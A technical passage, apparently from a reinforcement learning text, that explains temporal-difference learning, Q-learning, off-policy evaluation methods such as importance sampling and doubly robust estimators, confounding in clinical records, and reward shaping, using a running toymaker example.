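TD(0) also treats the transition frequencies in a small batch as if they were the true probabilities. Replaying the three transitions from the table until the estimates settle gives −46.4 for a success and −70 for a failure. In that record a failure is always followed by another failure, so the implied model has the toymaker losing 7 every period forever after the first failure.

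### Sutton's random walk

Sutton compared the methods on a row of seven states, A to G. Every walk starts at D and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches A, which counts as 0, or G, which counts as 1. The values of states B to F are the chances of ending at G, which are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and tried seven settings of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, measuring the root-mean-square error of the five estimates.

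In one experiment the program went through each training set repeatedly until the estimates settled. The average error was lowest at $\lambda = 0$, at about 0.19, and highest at $\lambda = 1$, at about 0.25. These values come from the corrected graph in the journal's *Erratum*, because the original paper printed the wrong one. The setting $\lambda = 1$ fits the recorded outcomes best, but fitting ten walks closely does not guarantee good predictions of new walks.

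In another experiment, the program processed each walk only once. All estimates started at 0.5, and each $\lambda$ was used with its best step size. Again $\lambda = 1$ did worst, but the best setting was now near 0.3. After a single walk through D, E and F to G, TD(0) changes only the estimate for F, whereas a higher $\lambda$ also changes those for E and D. With repeated passes, TD(0) updates the earlier estimates too, so the delay doesn't matter.

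The random walk suits TD well because it is exactly Markov and each training set is small. The experiment shows that TD can make better use of limited data, but 0.3 is not a recommended setting for other problems.

### When TD needs less data

By 2009, mathematicians had proved that batch TD is at least as statistically efficient as Monte Carlo, but not how much more efficient it can be. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) relates the size of the gain to trajectory pooling, the extent to which runs from different states pass through the same later states.

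Suppose ten novel positions have each occurred in one game, and all ten games then reached the same bad position, from which the true chance of winning is 10%. Monte Carlo estimates the value of each novel position from a single game, so each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3. TD estimates all of them from the same ten games, which lowers the standard deviation to about 0.095. If the games had reached ten different positions instead, TD would have no shared results to pool and so no advantage over Monte Carlo.

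TD's advantage over Monte Carlo also depends on how Monte Carlo uses its data. From a record of 1,000 periods under Policy A, batch TD estimates the value of a successful toy with a standard error of about 2.64. Monte Carlo's standard error is about 5.1 if it cuts the record into 14 separate runs, but 2.73 if it calculates a return from every success, with overlapping returns sharing later rewards.

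TD's advantage over Monte Carlo can be much larger for rare events, and *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) gives the first theory of this. Suppose an accident requires six faults in a row, each following the last with probability 0.1, and a simulator can start at any stage. With 1,000 simulated steps from each stage, TD can estimate the one-in-a-million chance of an accident to within about 23%. Monte Carlo needs more than 18 million complete runs from the beginning for the same accuracy.

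### Why TD converges

The values solve the equation $V = r + \gamma PV$, but a learner can't calculate the right-hand side without knowing $P$ and $r$. It can only observe random samples that average to the right-hand side. Stochastic approximation, which Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced in 1951, solves such equations by moving an estimate a small step towards each sample.

Suppose a simulator supplies one transition from every state at each update, and let $V_t$ be the estimates after $t$ updates with step size $\eta$. Subtracting the true values gives

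$$V_t - V = \big[I - \eta(I-\gamma P)\big](V_{t-1} - V) + \eta \times \text{noise}.$$

The first term is a partial Bellman sweep, which multiplies the largest error by at most $1 - \eta(1-\gamma)$. The noise has mean zero regardless of what happened before, so it largely cancels out over many small steps.

A larger step size reduces the starting error faster but leaves more noise in the estimates. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the toymaker's starting error may shrink by only 1% per update, so it can take about 500 updates to fall from 15.49 to below 0.1. Even then, noise keeps the estimate for a success moving around the true value with a standard deviation of about 4.4. With $\eta = 0.01$, the standard deviation falls to about 1.4, but the starting error takes ten times as long to shrink. For the estimates to converge exactly, the step sizes have to shrink over time. Their sum must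 be infinite so that the estimates can move any distance, and the sum of their squares must be finite so that the noise dies out.

### How many samples it takes

As before, $H$ is the expected lifetime $1/(1-\gamma)$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues prove that TD with a simulator brings every estimate to within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, with high probability, after a total number of samples of order

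$$\frac{S\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can do better in the worst case, apart from those factors. The learner can use either a constant step size suited to the number of updates or one that shrinks over time, and doesn't need to average its estimates afterwards.

For a fixed error, the number of samples needed per state grows as $H^3$. The one-step variances in a run add up to the variance of the return, which is at most of order $H^2$, so over $H$ periods they average at most order $H$. With $N$ samples per state, the one-step errors are then about $\sqrt{H/N}$, and they add up over about $H$ periods to an error of order $H \times \sqrt{H/N}$. A simpler argument gives $H^4$ because it assumes that every one-step target could vary by as much as $H$, which makes the total error about $H^2/\sqrt{N}$.

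Estimating the model and then solving the Bellman equation takes the same order of samples. The estimated model can be poor and still give accurate values. For a fixed $H$ and $\varepsilon$, a number of samples roughly proportional to $S$ is enough for accurate values, even though there may be $S^2$ transition probabilities to learn.

Most learners have no simulator and see states in the order they occur. Peng's earlier result for a single run grows in the same way. One difficulty is that neighbouring transitions are correlated. This hardly matters for the toymaker, whose successive states have a correlation of only 0.1, but a system that stays in one region for thousands of periods produces a lot of repetitive data.

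A learner can skip most transitions and update only with ones that are far apart. The updates then work about as well as with independent data, but choosing the gap requires knowing how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. In *Multiscale replay*, Nakul, Li and Pananjady (2026) remove this requirement by storing the run in memory and going through it in stages, with transitions far apart at first and closer together later. They prove that their method takes about as few updates as skipping with the ideal gap. It is a variant of experience replay, the common practice of training on transitions drawn at random from memory.

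### Estimating values from features

With a very large number of states, a program can't store an estimate for each. It can instead describe each state by a list of $K$ features $\phi(s)$ and estimate its value as a weighted sum $\phi(s)^\top\theta$. TD(0) then adjusts the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\phi(S_t).$$

Usually no choice of weights satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, because one sweep turns a weighted sum of features into something that isn't one. The projected Bellman equation adds a step that returns to the nearest weighted sum. If $\Phi$ is the matrix whose rows are the feature lists, and $\Pi$ finds the closest fit with each state's squared error weighted by its long-run share of time, the equation is

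$$\Phi\theta = \Pi\,(r + \gamma P\Phi\theta).$$

For example, if the toymaker uses one feature, equal to 2 for a success and 1 for a failure, the estimate for a success is always double the estimate for a failure. The true ratio is nearly 2.8.

| | Success | Failure | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 15.49 | 5.60 | 0 |
| Best fit to the exact values | 14.47 | 7.24 | 1.39 |
| Solution of the projected equation | 16.92 | 8.46 | 2.33 |

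Monte Carlo converges to the best fit, and TD(0) converges to the solution of the projected equation. The TD(0) solution is worse here because TD(0) learns from its own estimate of the next state's value, which the feature has distorted. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) describes the same problem with more general approximations. With Monte Carlo, errors stay near the states that the approximation fits badly, but TD also spreads them to the states that lead there.

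Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD($\lambda$) converges with probability 1 when it learns from a single endless run of the policy it evaluates. The process must be able to get from any state to any other without cycling with a fixed period, no feature may be a combination of the others, and the step sizes must shrink as above. The limit satisfies

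$$\|\Phi\theta - V\| \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma}\,\|\Pi V - V\|,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the weighted error. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor is 10 for TD(0), 1.9 for $\lambda = 0.9$ and 1 for $\lambda = 1$. The toymaker's actual ratio for TD(0) is 1.67.

The proof depends on the data coming from the policy itself, so that each state's error is weighted by the share of time the policy spends there in the long run. With these weights, neither averaging over next states nor projecting can increase the error, so a sweep followed by a projection multiplies it by at most $\gamma$. This also leads to a tighter bound for TD(0). The gap between the TD solution and the best fit is at most $\gamma$ times the TD solution's error, and it is perpendicular to the best fit's error. By Pythagoras' theorem, the TD solution's error is then at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times the best fit's, or 2.29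 times at $\gamma = 0.9$. With data from another policy, the argument fails and the learned weights can grow without limit. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a nonlinear formula, which they called somewhat contrived, with which TD diverges even on the policy's own data.

The bound seems to favour high values of $\lambda$, but it concerns the estimates after unlimited data. With limited data, the extra noise of a high $\lambda$ can matter more. In a shorter paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that experiments since Sutton's have often found that learning is faster with lower values.

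Least-squares TD, which Steven Bradtke and Andrew Barto introduced in 1996, solves the projected equation directly from the record:

$$\Big[\sum_t \phi(S_t)\big(\phi(S_t) - \gamma\phi(S_{t+1})\big)^{\!\top}\Big]\,\theta = \sum_t \phi(S_t)\,R_t.$$

It needs no step size and uses all the data at once. It takes about $K^2$ operations per transition, compared with about $K$ for TD(0), and also requires solving a system of $K$ equations. With a separate feature for each state, it gives the same answer as replaying the batch with TD(0). The three transitions from before, which gave −46.4 and −70 with separate estimates, give 12.6 and 6.3 with the toymaker's single feature. The difference is partly luck, but having fewer weights limits how much a single unlucky transition can distort the estimates.

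### From evaluation to better policies

State values alone don't tell the toymaker which action to take, because comparing actions requires knowing where each one leads. SARSA solves this by learning action values. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$, arriving in $s'$ and choosing the next action $a'$, it applies the TD update to the pair:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)].$$

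The name SARSA comes from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. The toymaker usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, because the estimate for an untried action never improves.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, replaces the action actually chosen next with the one that looks best:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

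Suppose the toymaker's estimates for a success are already right, at 22.20 with advertising and 21.53 without. Research after a failure earns 1 and leads to a success. The toymaker then skips advertising as an experiment. SARSA moves the estimate for research towards 1 + 0.9 × 21.53 = 20.37, while Q-learning moves it towards 1 + 0.9 × 22.20 = 20.98.

SARSA evaluates the policy the toymaker actually follows, including its experiments. If the toymaker keeps making the cheaper choice 5% of the time, a successful toy is worth 21.86 under that policy. SARSA can reach the optimal 22.20 only if the experiments become rarer over time without ever stopping. Q-learning applies stochastic approximation to the optimal Bellman equation, so it can reach the optimal values while the experiments continue, provided the toymaker keeps trying every action in every state. This guarantee applies when each action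 in each state has its own estimate, but not when the estimates are built from features.

Taking the maximum over estimated action values makes learning slower. If two actions are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the larger estimate is too high by 0.56 on average. Chen and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a simulator needs at most on the order of $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples for $A$ actions per state, again ignoring logarithms. They also report an example with four states and two actions in which the number of samples plain Q-learning needs does grow as $H^4$. If the model is estimated and then solved, the number grows only as $H^3$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the difference is a factor of about 100, though model-based methods need more memory.

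The learner can improve a policy before fully evaluating it. Li and colleagues combine policy mirror descent with single TD updates, so that each new policy starts from the previous policy's imperfect action values. They prove that this method gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy using on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples from one continuing run. Earlier guarantees for learning from a single run required an accurate evaluation at every step.

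### Evaluation inside a transformer

In all these methods, learning changes stored estimates or weights. A transformer can also estimate values with fixed weights, using a record of states and rewards in its input. Xie and colleagues study how this could work with softmax attention, the kind transformers normally use. Softmax attention lets each item in the input take a weighted average of information from the others. Earlier theory used a simplified, linear form of attention.

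They construct weights that make each layer perform one round of TD. The layer calculates the TD error of every transition in the input, then adds a weighted average of these errors to each state's estimate, with more weight on transitions from similar states. If the average for each state puts all its weight on transitions from that state, the layer performs exactly one Bellman sweep on the model estimated from the input. In that ideal case, with a very long record and estimates starting from zero, 15 layers would estimate the value of the toymaker's success as 13.4, and three layers would estimate it as 8.2.

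They prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor per layer, down to a level that falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a record of $n$ transitions. The record must include every state, and attention must be sharply focused, so that at $\gamma = 0.9$ more than 95% of each state's attention weight must go to its own transitions. They also prove that the constructed weights minimise a TD-based training loss in the limit of long records and then many layers. Other weights might minimise it too, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find these.

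In experiments, a 15-layer transformer with the constructed weights became more accurate on 300 random problems as the record grew. Xie and colleagues also trained a three-layer model on about 3,000 randomly generated versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem, and repeated the training with five random seeds. The learned weights resembled the construction, with positive signs for the reward and the next state's value, a negative sign for the present state's value, and attention focused on matching states. But all three layers shared the same weights, and the researchers fixed some of them in advance so that the model couldn't overwrite its input. The results show that small transformers of this kind can learn to carry out TD, but they don't establish that large language models do.

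## Can a policy be evaluated with data collected under another policy?

A toymaker who has so far decided every expense by tossing a fair coin may want to know what Policy B would earn before committing to it. The question is more pressing in healthcare, where trying an unproven treatment policy could harm patients. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, reports that this risk makes live tests rarely feasible, so researchers turn to off-policy evaluation. They estimate the value of a target policy from data that another policy, the behaviour policy, has already produced.

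### What the data must contain

The coverage condition requires the behaviour policy $b$ to have a positive probability of reaching every state-action pair that the target policy $\pi$ can reach. Policy A does not meet this condition for Policy B, because the toymaker never spends anything under Policy A. The data from Policy A would be the same whether advertising raised the chance of a success to 0.8 or lowered it to 0.1.

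*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluating a policy requires coverage only of what that policy does, which makes it easier than finding the best policy. To evaluate B, the toymaker needs records of advertising after successes and research after failures, but none of saving. Coverage is a condition on probabilities, so even when it holds, a finite data set may contain no example of an action that matters to the target policy (Yu, Li and Zhou, *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, 2026).

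### Importance sampling

If we divide a run's probability under $\pi$ by its probability under $b$, the transition probabilities in the two products cancel, because they are the same under both policies. What remains is the weight

$$\rho_{0:H-1} = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(A_t|S_t)}{b(A_t|S_t)}.$$

Multiplying each recorded return by its weight and averaging gives an unbiased estimate of the target policy's value, since

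$$E_b[\rho_{0:H-1}\,G] = \sum_{\text{runs}} p_b \,\frac{p_\pi}{p_b}\, G = \sum_{\text{runs}} p_\pi\, G = E_\pi[G].$$

This requires knowing the behaviour policy's action probabilities but nothing about the transition probabilities.

The per-decision form removes some unnecessary noise. The reward in period $t$ can't depend on later actions, and each later ratio averages 1 whatever has happened before, because $\sum_a b(a|s)\,\pi(a|s)/b(a|s) = 1$. We can therefore leave the later ratios out:

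$$V_\pi = E_b\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \rho_{0:t}\, R_t\Big].$$

For the toymaker's coin-toss data and Policy B, each ratio is 2 if the toymaker spent money and 0 otherwise. A run of $H$ periods therefore has weight $2^H$ with probability $2^{-H}$, and weight 0 otherwise. At $H = 20$, about one run in a million has a nonzero weight, and that weight is about a million. The table gives the standard deviation of the undiscounted estimate from a single run that starts with a success.

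| Periods | Running B itself | Whole-run weights | Per-decision weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.6 | 60.9 | 37.6 |
| 10 | 21.5 | 988 | 335 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 54,000 | 10,700 |

To estimate B's 20-period total of 42.2 with a standard error of 1, the toymaker would need about 1,000 runs of B, or 115 million coin-toss runs with per-decision weights.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. In this example, it averages the runs that followed B throughout. About 100 of 1,600 four-period runs do, and the standard error falls from 1.5 with ordinary whole-run weights to about 1.2. However, the estimate is biased when there are few runs. Thomas and Brunskill (2016) explain in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that with a single run the weight cancels, so the result estimates the behaviour policy's value instead.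 At 20 periods, probably none of the 1,600 runs would follow B throughout, so there would be no runs to average.

The behaviour policy's probabilities are often unrecorded, for example when doctors made the decisions. Analysts then have to estimate them, which biases the weights, as noted in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026).

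### Models and fitted Q evaluation

The toymaker can instead estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from the coin-toss data, then solve the Bellman equation for Policy B. This takes only about 1,400 runs for a standard error of 1, by the usual large-sample approximation. The method can use every period in which the toymaker spent money, even if the choices in the rest of the run differ from Policy B's. The reduction in runs depends on the Markov property, which lets the method treat every advertised success as the same situation, whatever came before it.

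Fitted Q evaluation skips the model and estimates action values directly. It starts from some guess $Q_0$ and repeatedly solves a regression problem over the recorded transitions $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)$:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{f} \sum_i \Big[f(s_i,a_i) - r_i - \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s'_i)\,Q_k(s'_i,a')\Big]^2.$$

The regression uses no importance weights. It takes the recorded action as an input, and the target policy affects it only through the actions that policy would choose next.

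Both methods have low variance but can be badly biased. If the regression formula can't represent the true action values, more data won't remove the bias, and if the target policy favours actions that are rare in the data, the formula has to extrapolate. Jiang and Li (2015, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*) stress that the data generally can't be used to determine the size of this bias. With a learned model, small errors in each predicted step also accumulate over long runs.

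### Doubly robust estimators

Jiang and Li combine the two approaches. They take estimates $\hat Q$ and $\hat V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\hat Q(s,a)$ from a model or a regression, and use importance weights only to correct the estimates' errors. Working backwards from the end of a run, where $D_H = 0$,

$$D_t = \hat V(S_t) + \rho_t\big[R_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(S_t,A_t)\big].$$

If $\hat Q$ is zero everywhere, the estimator reduces to per-decision importance sampling. If the action probabilities are known and $\hat Q$ is estimated from separate data, the estimate is unbiased even when $\hat Q$ is inaccurate, because $\rho_t\hat Q(S_t,A_t)$ averages to $\hat V(S_t)$. The estimate also tends to be good when the probabilities are wrong but $\hat Q$ is accurate, which is why statisticians call such estimators doubly robust.

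They don't remove the difficulty with long runs, however. Even with exact action values, the standard deviation of the toymaker estimate at 20 periods is about 8,600, compared with 10,700 for per-decision weights. Jiang and Li derive a variance formula that explains this. Accurate action values remove the noise from the behaviour policy's choice of actions, but the squared weights still multiply the variance from rewards and transitions. The method therefore helps most when the environment is nearly deterministic.

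Thomas and Brunskill reduce the variance further by normalising the weights, as in weighted importance sampling. Their MAGIC estimator then blends the resulting estimate with a purely model-based one, in proportions chosen to minimise the estimated mean squared error. In their simulations, its error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier estimators.

### Ratios of occupancy measures

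Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, avoid the long products altogether by weighting single periods instead of runs. Their weights use $w(s) = d_\pi(s)/d_b(s)$, the ratio of the two policies' long-run occupancy shares. The gain of the target policy is then

$$g_\pi = E_{(s,a)\sim d_b}\left[w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{b(a|s)}\,r(s,a)\right],$$

and with discounted occupancies the same formula gives $1-\gamma$ times the discounted value.

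In the long run, the toymaker has a successful toy 11/18 of the time when tossing a coin and 14/18 of the time under Policy B. The ratio of Policy B's frequency to the coin's is 14/11 for a success and 4/7 for a failure. The coin picks Policy B's action only half the time, so each ratio is multiplied by 2, giving a weight of 2.55 for every period with advertising and 1.14 for every period with research. These weights don't depend on the length of the run, and they give the correct gain of 2.

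The state ratios are unknown, but they have to satisfy a balance condition. After reweighting, the flow into each state must match the time spent there, which means that for every function $f$,

$$E_b\left[\Big(w(S)\,\frac{\pi(A|S)}{b(A|S)} - w(S')\Big) f(S')\right] = 0.$$

Liu and colleagues choose a family of functions $f$, such as those a neural network can represent, and search for the $w$ that comes closest to satisfying this for the worst $f$ in the family. If the family is too small, wrong ratios can satisfy it for every $f$ they check. They prove that including the target policy's value function in the family is enough to bound the error in the estimated reward. The method also assumes that the states have the Markov property and that the behaviour policy visits all of them.

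The occupancy ratios can also serve as the weights in a doubly robust estimator, as in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019). The estimate is accurate if either the ratios or the value estimates are accurate.

### Why TD can diverge

Temporal-difference learning can also fail on another policy's data, even when the ratios $\rho_t$ correct for the choice of actions. The ratios don't correct for how often each state appears, and the proof of convergence with features relied on that frequency. The estimates can then grow without limit if a program combines approximate values, targets that use its own estimates (bootstrapping) and data from another policy. This combination is commonly called the "deadly triad" (Na and Lee, 2026, *R-GTD*).

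Leemon Baird published the standard example in 1995. In its usual form it has seven states, and all rewards are zero, so all true values are zero too. The target policy always moves to state 7. The behaviour policy moves to a state chosen at random, so it visits all seven equally often. The program estimates the value of each state $i$ from 1 to 6 as $2\theta_i + \theta_8$, and that of state 7 as $\theta_7 + 2\theta_8$. Setting every weight to zero would be exactly right. Suppose instead that $\theta_7$ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A sweep of average TD updates with step size 0.01 then goes as follows:

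1. The estimates start at 3 for states 1 to 6 and 12 for state 7.
2. Since the target policy leads to state 7 from everywhere, every state's target is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The TD error is 8.88 in each of the first six states and −0.12 in state 7.
3. The six positive errors all raise the shared weight $\theta_8$, which counts double in state 7's estimate. State 7's own small error hardly lowers it.
4. The estimates are now 3.89 for the first six states and 13.06 for state 7. The target has risen to 12.93, so the six errors have grown from 8.88 to 9.04.

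After 100 sweeps the estimates are about 241 and 295, and a smaller step size only delays the growth. Removing any one of the three ingredients prevents the growth. If the data came from the target policy, the process would stay in state 7, where each update lowers the estimate. The estimates would also settle at zero if each state had its own estimate, or if the updates used full returns.

### Gradient TD

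TD moves the present state's estimate towards a target and ignores the fact that the same change in weights also moves the target. Gradient TD takes this into account. It minimises the error in the projected Bellman equation,

$$\tfrac12\,\big\|\Pi\,(r + \gamma P\Phi\theta) - \Phi\theta\big\|^2,$$

where $r$ and $P$ belong to the target policy and the norm weights states by how often they appear in the data. The version called GTD2, which Richard Sutton and colleagues published in 2009, keeps a second set of weights $u$ that learns to predict the TD error from the features. Writing $\phi$ and $\phi'$ for the features of the present and next states, the updates are

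$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\,(\rho_t\delta_t - \phi^\top u)\,\phi, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\rho_t\,(\phi - \gamma\phi')\,(\phi^\top u).$$

The term with $\phi'$ accounts for how the target moves. The method converges for linear features and data from any behaviour policy with coverage, provided the step sizes are suitable and a certain matrix is invertible.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good answer. Take the toymaker's single feature from before, 2 for a success and 1 for a failure, with Policy B as the target and $\gamma = 0.9$. If a share $p$ of the recorded periods begins with a success, the average TD update changes the weight in proportion to

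$$(13p - 5) + (0.53 - 1.29p)\,\theta.$$

With $p = 0.45$, TD and gradient TD both converge to the values 33.7 and 16.8, well above the true values, 22.20 and 12.31. With $p = 0.40$, the coefficient of $\theta$ is positive, so TD diverges, while gradient TD converges to −28.6 and −14.3. Long coin-toss runs have more successes than this, but a record of short runs that begin with a failure could easily have fewer.

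At $p = 0.53/1.29$, or about 41%, the coefficient of $\theta$ is zero and the projected equation has no solution. With more features, the coefficient becomes a matrix, and earlier proofs for gradient TD assume that it is invertible. Na and Lee drop this assumption. They allow a small error in the projected equation and penalise both the error and the size of the estimates. They prove that this regularised method always has a unique solution and converges to it. When the matrix is invertible, that solution approaches GTD2's solution as the penalty on the error grows.

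In the toymaker's singular case, their formula gives both states a value of 0. This solution is stable and unique, but it gives no information about Policy B. Their analysis also assumes that no feature is a linear combination of the others, so it doesn't cover Baird's example, which has eight weights for seven states.

### How the methods compare

Researchers test off-policy evaluation methods in simulators, where they can run the target policy to find its true value. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced the DOPE benchmark, which has 10 to 96 target policies per task, with true values calculated from at least 1,000 runs of each policy. It measures the absolute error of the estimates, how well they rank the policies, and how much value one would lose by picking the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best policy.

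Fu and colleagues compared six families of methods on two sets of simulated control tasks. In the easier set, the data covered many situations and the target policies had learned from the same data. The harder set had narrower data and target policies trained separately. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance, was 0.69 on the easier set and 0.25 on the harder one. Learned models and fitted Q evaluation did best on the easier set. On the harder set, fitted Q evaluation had the lowest absolute error, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimates ranked the policies better. When fitted Q evaluation failed, it tended to greatly overestimate poor policies, which could lead someone to deploy one.

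The design put importance sampling at a disadvantage by making it use estimated action probabilities. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) found that importance sampling and doubly robust estimates were more accurate with the true probabilities, which online shops and music services can easily record.

Later comparisons give different rankings. In *STITCH-OPE*, Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods on five simulated control tasks. Their own method, which generates short stretches of behaviour with a diffusion model and joins them together, did best on 11 of 15 measures. The performance of the older methods depended heavily on the task. Fitted Q evaluation had a rank correlation of 0.89 on balancing a pendulum and −0.03 on a running robot, while a method based on occupancy ratios had −0.40 on the pendulum and 0.80 on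 the running robot. On a hopping robot, importance sampling had the second-lowest error of six methods over 128 steps, but the second-highest over 256 steps or more.

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues studied small data sets of 4 to 160 runs. They paired data sets with target policies to make 6,700 test cases from four simulated domains, the last built from intensive-care data on sepsis. Their method, InCOPE, is a transformer that learns from thousands of synthetic decision problems with known answers, then estimates a new policy's value without further training. The table shows mean absolute errors.

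| Method | Grid navigation | Tumour treatment | Vehicle dispatch | Sepsis treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 1.52 | 1.23 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.98 | 2.33 | 13.25 | 0.47 |
| Learned model | 0.95 | 1.69 | 1.37 | 0.21 |
| InCOPE, trained for the domain | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

Fitted Q evaluation did worse than weighted importance sampling in three of the four domains, so its good results in DOPE don't carry over to small data sets of this kind.

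InCOPE's advantage comes from what it learned in training, but relying on that is also its main risk. When Yu and colleagues replaced the rewards in the synthetic tumour problems with random ones, its error rose from 0.66 to 3.83. They also trained a version without the recorded data, and in grid navigation its error was 0.81, compared with 0.79 for the full version on the same tests. Such an estimate mostly reflects what is typical of the training problems and could be badly wrong for an unusual one. In vehicle dispatch, by contrast, removing the data more than tripled the error.

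### How far to trust an estimate from hospital records

*APRIL* (2025) points out that real data rarely come with a true value to check an estimate against. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) applied fitted Q evaluation to MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and estimated the value of its learned treatment policy at 0.679 (95% confidence interval 0.673 to 0.686). The clinicians' value was 0.528 (0.520 to 0.536). Splitting the records by date, so that the test patients came later than the training patients, lowered the learned policy's estimate by only 0.014. The paper calls this observational evidence, not proof of clinical benefit.

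That caution is justified, because the intervals measure only how much the estimate would vary with a different sample of patients. They don't account for bias in the regression or the effect of anything missing from the records. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* suggests using off-policy evaluation to decide whether to deploy a policy, and treats a narrow interval above the behaviour policy's value as a sign that deployment is safe. The learned treatment policy would pass this test easily, but a harmful policy could also pass if the bias in its estimate were large enough.

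The most serious bias is confounding, which occurs when something unrecorded affects both the decision and the outcome. Suppose that after half of all failures the toymaker has a promising prototype, which nobody records. Research succeeds with probability 0.9 when there is a prototype and 0.5 when there isn't, so the average is 0.7 as before. If the toymaker does research 80% of the time with a prototype and 20% of the time without one, research succeeds in 82% of the recorded attempts. A model estimated from these records gives Policy B a gain of about 2.7 instead of 2, and more data would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. Doctors often have unrecorded information too, such as how ill a patient looks.

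Medical studies often report several estimators. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), for example, uses a learned model, fitted Q evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimate. Comparing estimators can expose problems that affect only some of them, such as extreme weights or a poor regression. But all four would overrate research in the toymaker's record, because they assume that the recorded state explains the choice of action. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) therefore treats agreement between estimators as a diagnostic and warns against ignoring the assumptions they share.

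*DeepEN* (2025), which learns a policy for tube feeding in intensive care, converts its doubly robust estimates into clinical outcomes using the relationship observed under the clinicians' policy. This makes the estimates easier to interpret, but the records don't show that the same relationship would hold under the new policy. Where it is safe, randomising some decisions and recording the probabilities avoids confounding by unrecorded factors, because those factors can't influence a random choice.

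## Which changes to the rewards alter the ranking of policies?

All the methods so far assume the rewards are known. In practice somebody has to choose them, and two people describing the same business can choose different numbers. Some of these differences leave the ranking of policies unchanged, while others change which policy is best.

### Changes that leave the ranking alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the order stays the same. Adding a constant $k$ to the reward in every period raises every discounted value by $k/(1-\gamma)$ and every gain by $k$, which doesn't change the order either.

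Adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking of policies when the policy affects how soon the process ends. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 per step and can take a route of three steps or one of five, for totals of −3 and −5. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the totals become 3 and 5. The longer route now ranks higher, and a policy that never arrives ranks highest.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping, the practice of adding rewards that guide a learner towards good behaviour. They give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a run of $N$ periods the additions come to

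$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(S_N) - \Phi(S_0),$$

because the potential of every state in between appears once with each sign and cancels. With finitely many states, the first term on the right vanishes as $N$ grows. Shaping therefore lowers the value of state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$ under every policy, and no comparison changes. In a process that ends, the same holds if the end state has a potential of zero.

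In the original toymaker example with $\gamma = 0.9$, a potential of 10 for a success and 0 for a failure adds 9 to the reward when a failure turns into a success, subtracts 10 when a success turns into a failure, and subtracts 1 between two successes. The expected reward for a successful toy falls from 4 to 1.2 with advertising and from 6 to 0.5 without. After a failure, it becomes 1.3 with research and 0.6 without. Even a toymaker who looks only one period ahead would now choose Policy B, and B is still better than A by 6.70 from either state.

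If the potential is a policy's own value function, shaping turns the rewards into advantages, as in the algorithm of Graur and colleagues. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potential added to its action values. This is because the shaping terms change the TD error exactly as adding the potential to its two value estimates would. A potential therefore works as an initial guess about the values, and experience can correct a bad guess.

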